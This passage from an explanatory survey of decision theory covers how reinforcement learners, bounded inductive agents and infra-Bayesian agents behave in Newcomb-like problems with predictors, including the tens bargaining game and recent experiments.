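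They also disagreed about whether fairness matters here. One side thought an agent could do well in this problem without doing worse in others, so they saw no point in defining the problem as unfair. The other side suspected at first that an agent that did well here would do worse elsewhere. In reply, someone proposed an agent that first works out what kind of problem it faces and then uses whichever decision theory is best for that kind. But the agent would have to classify the problem quickly, because a predictor with little computing time may not be able to follow a long classification. The proposal therefore needs to specify how early the agent must finish classifying the problem.

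### The tens game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game between a human and an updateless agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because the most it can get against a 9 is $1. The human can't simulate anything, and gets $9 just by knowing that the agent will predict the number and choose the best response to it. According to a commenter on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Drescher may have devised his problem as a simplified version of this game. The human takes the role of the weaker predictor, and the agent loses money because it treats the human's number as fixed once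 it has calculated it.

The agent loses because the human knows that it will give way. Its ability to predict does no damage by itself. If the human didn't know about that ability, they might write 5, and the agent would get $5. If the human knew that the agent would answer any number above 5 with a 10 instead of giving way, they would do best to write 5.

The agent can also discourage high numbers without always refusing them. Suppose it answers 5 with 5, but answers 9 with 1 half the time and with 10 the other half. The human then averages $4.50 from writing 9 and would do better to write 5. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the general point that decision theory turns into game theory when a predictor forecasts what an agent would do in situations that may not arise. Here, the human chooses 5 based on a forecast of how the agent would answer 9, even though the human never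 writes 9.

Refusing high numbers works only against opponents who can foresee it. Let h be the fraction of opponents who can work out the agent's policy, and suppose the rest always write 9. An agent that always gives way gets $1 from each opponent. An agent that answers 5 with 5 and refuses anything higher gets $5 from each opponent who can work out its policy and nothing from the rest, for an average of $5 × h. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if more than a fifth of opponents can foresee it.

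## Agents that learn from repeated encounters with a predictor

The agents described so far start with a description of the problem, in the form of probabilities, a causal graph or the text of a program. An agent that meets the same predictor many times doesn't need one. It can try each action, record the money it gets, and do more of whatever pays best. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies programs that learn from rewards in this way. Such an agent follows no decision theory, but its choices may come to match those of EDT, CDT or FDT.

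### Environments that respond to a policy

Researchers usually model the learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The agent takes an action in some state, gets a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the old state and the action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) drop this restriction. In a Newcomblike decision process, the reward and the next state can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which is the probability of each action in each state.

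Their example is a trial in which self-driving cars drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. The trial may show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But if the cars then drive carefully every day, other drivers will learn that the cars give way, and will start cutting in front of them. The trial measured the effect of careful acts, but not of a careful policy that everyone knows about.

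Bell and colleagues write Newcomb's problem as a process with one state. The clear box holds $5. The predictor knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing, and puts $10 in the opaque box with that probability. One-boxing is then worth 10p on average, and two-boxing 10p + 5. Two-boxing is $5 better under any fixed policy, but the policy as a whole earns:

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is therefore always to one-box.

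### Policies that a learner can settle on

A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a pays. After taking a and getting reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

New Q(a) = (1 − α) × Q(a) + α × r

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1 and the estimate is 9, a reward of 15 raises the estimate to 9.6. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by taking another. An epsilon-greedy learner explores with a small probability. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with more for higher estimates, and relies more on the estimates over time.

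Bell and colleagues' main result concerns what philosophers call ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action that looks best, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Under any other policy, a different action would eventually look better, and the learner would switch to it. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns $5 a round, compared with $10 for one-boxing. A learner that stops exploring can still settle on one-boxing, because it may never find out what two-boxing would have paid.

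The theorem doesn't say that every learner ends up two-boxing, because a learner may never settle. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner takes the action it prefers 95 per cent of the time, and the predictor always knows its current policy. The average rewards are:

| | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|
| While the learner prefers one-boxing | $9.50 | $14.50 |
| While the learner prefers two-boxing | $0.50 | $5.50 |

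A learner that starts out preferring two-boxing keeps that preference because experience confirms it. One that starts out preferring one-boxing still two-boxes occasionally, and earns so much when it does that it switches. The predictor then usually leaves the opaque box empty, so the learner's estimate for two-boxing drops below the $9.50 it remembers from one-boxing, and it switches back. If each estimate is the average of all past rewards for that action, the two estimates are equal when the learner prefers one-boxing about 94 per cent of the time. The learner never settles on a policy, but it earns about $9.47 a round, nearly as much as a committed one-boxer.

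### Learning that never settles

In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, fleeing carries no penalty, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. Deliberational CDT stops at the same mixture. An epsilon-greedy learner can't settle on it because it always has one preferred action, and that preference keeps switching between the cities.

Softmax learners can reach mixed policies. In another version, surviving is worth 10, dying in Aleppo is worth 5, and dying in Damascus is worth nothing. Going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. Simulated softmax learners reliably found this policy, provided they increased their reliance on the estimates slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which the rewards push a learner away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.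 They prove that a softmax learner will almost surely never settle on that policy.

Even the long-run share of each action may not settle. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes each move as often as the agent does. A win is worth 1 and a loss −10. When the agent mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper starts to look best. The agent switches to paper, and later to scissors. In five simulated runs, epsilon-greedy learners cycled through the moves this way, staying longer on each as time passed. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the shares never converge, but have not proved it.

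### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

These learners estimate the value of single actions, while others try out whole policies and compare the payoffs. Bell and colleagues note that learners of this second kind in earlier work usually converge to the policy that EDT ranks highest. With the $5 and $10 boxes, such a learner compares $10 for always one-boxing with $5 for always two-boxing, so it one-boxes.

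An EDT agent that plans several actions in a row also has to decide whether to evaluate actions or policies. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that EDT can be extended to such plans in two ways, but CDT in only one. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen so far, a its next action, π its policy for the steps after that, and e its next observation. The agent predicts e with one of these probabilities:

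Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π)

Sequential CDT: P(e | h, do(a))

It then chooses the plan with the highest expected total utility among those it would still want to carry out at every later step. CDT has only one version because intervening on later actions gives the agent no evidence about the next observation.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. An agent can pay 4 to have a doctor remove any parasite, and an infected agent that doesn't go loses 10 through illness. Among agents that don't see the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one 20 per cent of the time. Petting the kitten is worth 1, and 80 per cent of infected agents and 20 per cent of healthy ones would pet it.

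Both evidential agents would leave a kitten alone, because petting it is evidence of infection. An action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it sees the doctor and accepts the loss of 4. A policy-evidential agent treats its plan to leave any kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and stays at home.

The figure of −3.5 depends on the model's odd treatment of agents that meet no kitten. They still take a second action, which has no effect, and only half of them take the one that matches the plan. If all of them did, the value would be −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. The example works better if we condition on what agents would do if they met a kitten. Only 20 per cent of those who would leave it alone are infected, so skipping the doctor is worth −2 for them.

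Policy-evidential EDT is still not updateless. Suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. The plan "look, then one-box whatever is there" has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking. But the agent knows that it would take both boxes after looking, so it rules out that plan and doesn't look. In this it resembles the EDT agent that would pay for a blindfold.

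### Testing hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for learners with limited computing time. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis, in their sense, is a rule that recommends an option for each problem and states the reward it will bring, which they call its promise. The agent must meet two conditions:

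- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promises and rewards in these tests grows without limit.

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account that receives a small allowance every round. The hypothesis bids the reward it forecasts, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, charges it the bid and credits it with the reward. A hypothesis that keeps overestimating the reward therefore runs out of money and stops winning. The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves.

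This standard leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, and payoffs divided by $1,001,000 so that none is above 1, one-boxing pays about 0.999 and two-boxing about 0.001.

1. Consider the hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises exactly what it pays. It never falls short in a test.
2. The agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis, so from some round onwards its own estimate must be at least 0.999.
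3. Its estimates can't be too high on average, so its average reward must also reach 0.999 in the long run.
4. Two-boxing pays only 0.001, so the agent must one-box in almost every round.

A hypothesis that two-boxing yields a reward of 1 fails its tests, because the predictor foresees each test and leaves the opaque box empty. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally act in line with EDT, although the agents don't calculate conditional probabilities.

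The agents also learn to turn down a simplified adversarial offer. One option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew the value of each option would have to choose the one it knew it wouldn't choose. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this contradiction because they never ask what an option would have paid if the agent had taken it.

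Their guarantees apply only in the long run, so an agent could meet the standard and still two-box for the first million rounds. The standard also puts few constraints on how two such agents play against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, but each is guaranteed only the payoff from mutual defection.

### Planning for the worst case

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability and updates these as it learns, but it can become confidently wrong if none of the hypotheses is true. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, told the podcast AXRP that an agent facing a predictor has no true hypothesis. The agent can only work with hypotheses simpler than itself, and a predictor that simulates the agent is at least as complex as the agent. Her argument doesn't cover predictors with much less computing power than the agent, because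 the agent can simulate them.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For instance, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit in this sequence is 0" includes every distribution for which that is true, whatever it implies about the other bits. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. It values a policy by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it:

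Infra-Bayesian rule: choose the policy π with the highest min E[U | π], where the minimum is over the distributions in the set

We can represent a perfect predictor with a set of environments, one for each possible forecast, and an imaginary rule that gives the agent an infinite reward if it proves the forecast wrong. A wrong forecast is then never the worst case. One-boxing yields $1,000,000 if the forecast was one-boxing and an infinite reward otherwise, so its worst case is $1,000,000. The worst case for two-boxing is $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

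The agent's way of updating also makes it behave like an updateless agent. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent still counts their expected utility. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging tosses a coin instead of working out a digit of pi, asks for $100 on heads, and offers a prize of $1,000,000 on tails. After seeing heads, the agent still values paying at 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,950, and refusing at $0. Kosoy says infra-Bayesianism is the first fully formal version of updateless decision theory.

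### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues described what they call the first working agent of this kind. It handles only problems with one state and a finite number of outcomes. They first checked it on four problems where it repeatedly chooses between two arms, each giving a reward of 1 with a fixed probability. Given a single precise hypothesis set, it made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

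In their Newcomb test, the clear box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's policy with an accuracy between 0.5 and 1. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, which is also EDT's threshold for these payoffs. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it learned nothing. The test therefore shows that the agent calculates correctly, but not that it could discover the predictor for itself.

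Another test had two arms and no predictor. The first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change every round, perhaps to trick the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent used for comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that considered all the combinations equally likely would also have chosen the second arm.

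The last experiment did involve learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and planned for the worse possibility. The Bayesian agents started by assigning it a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. A "greedy" agent always took the action with the highest expected value, while one using "Thompson sampling" drew a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acted as if it were true. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than it would if it knew which world it was in and followed the best policy.

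| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Agent's initial probability of a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
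| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents that badly underestimated the risk, but no better than a greedy one that estimated it correctly. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution gave it about a hundred times the median regret of the greedy agent. The results support planning for the worst when an agent has no good estimate of a serious risk. The experiment didn't test whether this helps against predictors, because its payoffs didn't depend on the agent's policy.

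### Exploration the predictor cannot foresee

The value-based learner drifts towards two-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the predictor knows how likely the learner is to explore but not when it will, as with the logical-induction agent above.

If the predictor instead forecasts every act, including exploratory ones, with 0.9 accuracy, one-boxing pays 0.9 × $10 = $9 on average and two-boxing pays 0.1 × $15 + 0.9 × $5 = $6. As Bell and colleagues point out, this version of the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the same learner will learn to one-box.

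Unforeseen randomness also affects which goal a learner should have. Many researchers want learners to minimise regret, which is the reward a learner misses by not taking the best action, with the environment's response to its policy held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which always one-boxing earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because two-boxing would have earned 1. Always two-boxing earns only 0.25 but has no regret. A learner that minimises regret will therefore two-box and earn less, because, like CDT, it compares actions while holding the contents of the box fixed.

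The same distinction matters in XOR blackmail. If the predictor foresees every act, a learner that estimates the value of each action will pay, as an EDT agent does, because it finds termites whenever it refuses. If the predictor foresees only the learner's usual response, an unexpected refusal saves $1,000 and doesn't affect the termites, so the learner will refuse. A learner that compares whole policies will also refuse, as updateless EDT does.

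The table extends this to three problems. The middle column shows the choice a learner can settle on. The transparent boxes problem here has a predictor that sometimes makes mistakes.

| | Learner values actions, predictor foresees exploration | Learner values actions, predictor foresees only the usual policy | Learner values whole policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Two boxes | One box |
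| Transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Theory with the same choices | EDT | CDT | FDT |

Random exploration can also break a correlation that would mislead an EDT agent. If a learner pets kittens at random, the parasite no longer influences the learner's choice, and the learner finds that petting is harmless. But learning from rewards can't distinguish FDT from updateless EDT in these problems, because both recommend the choices in the last column.
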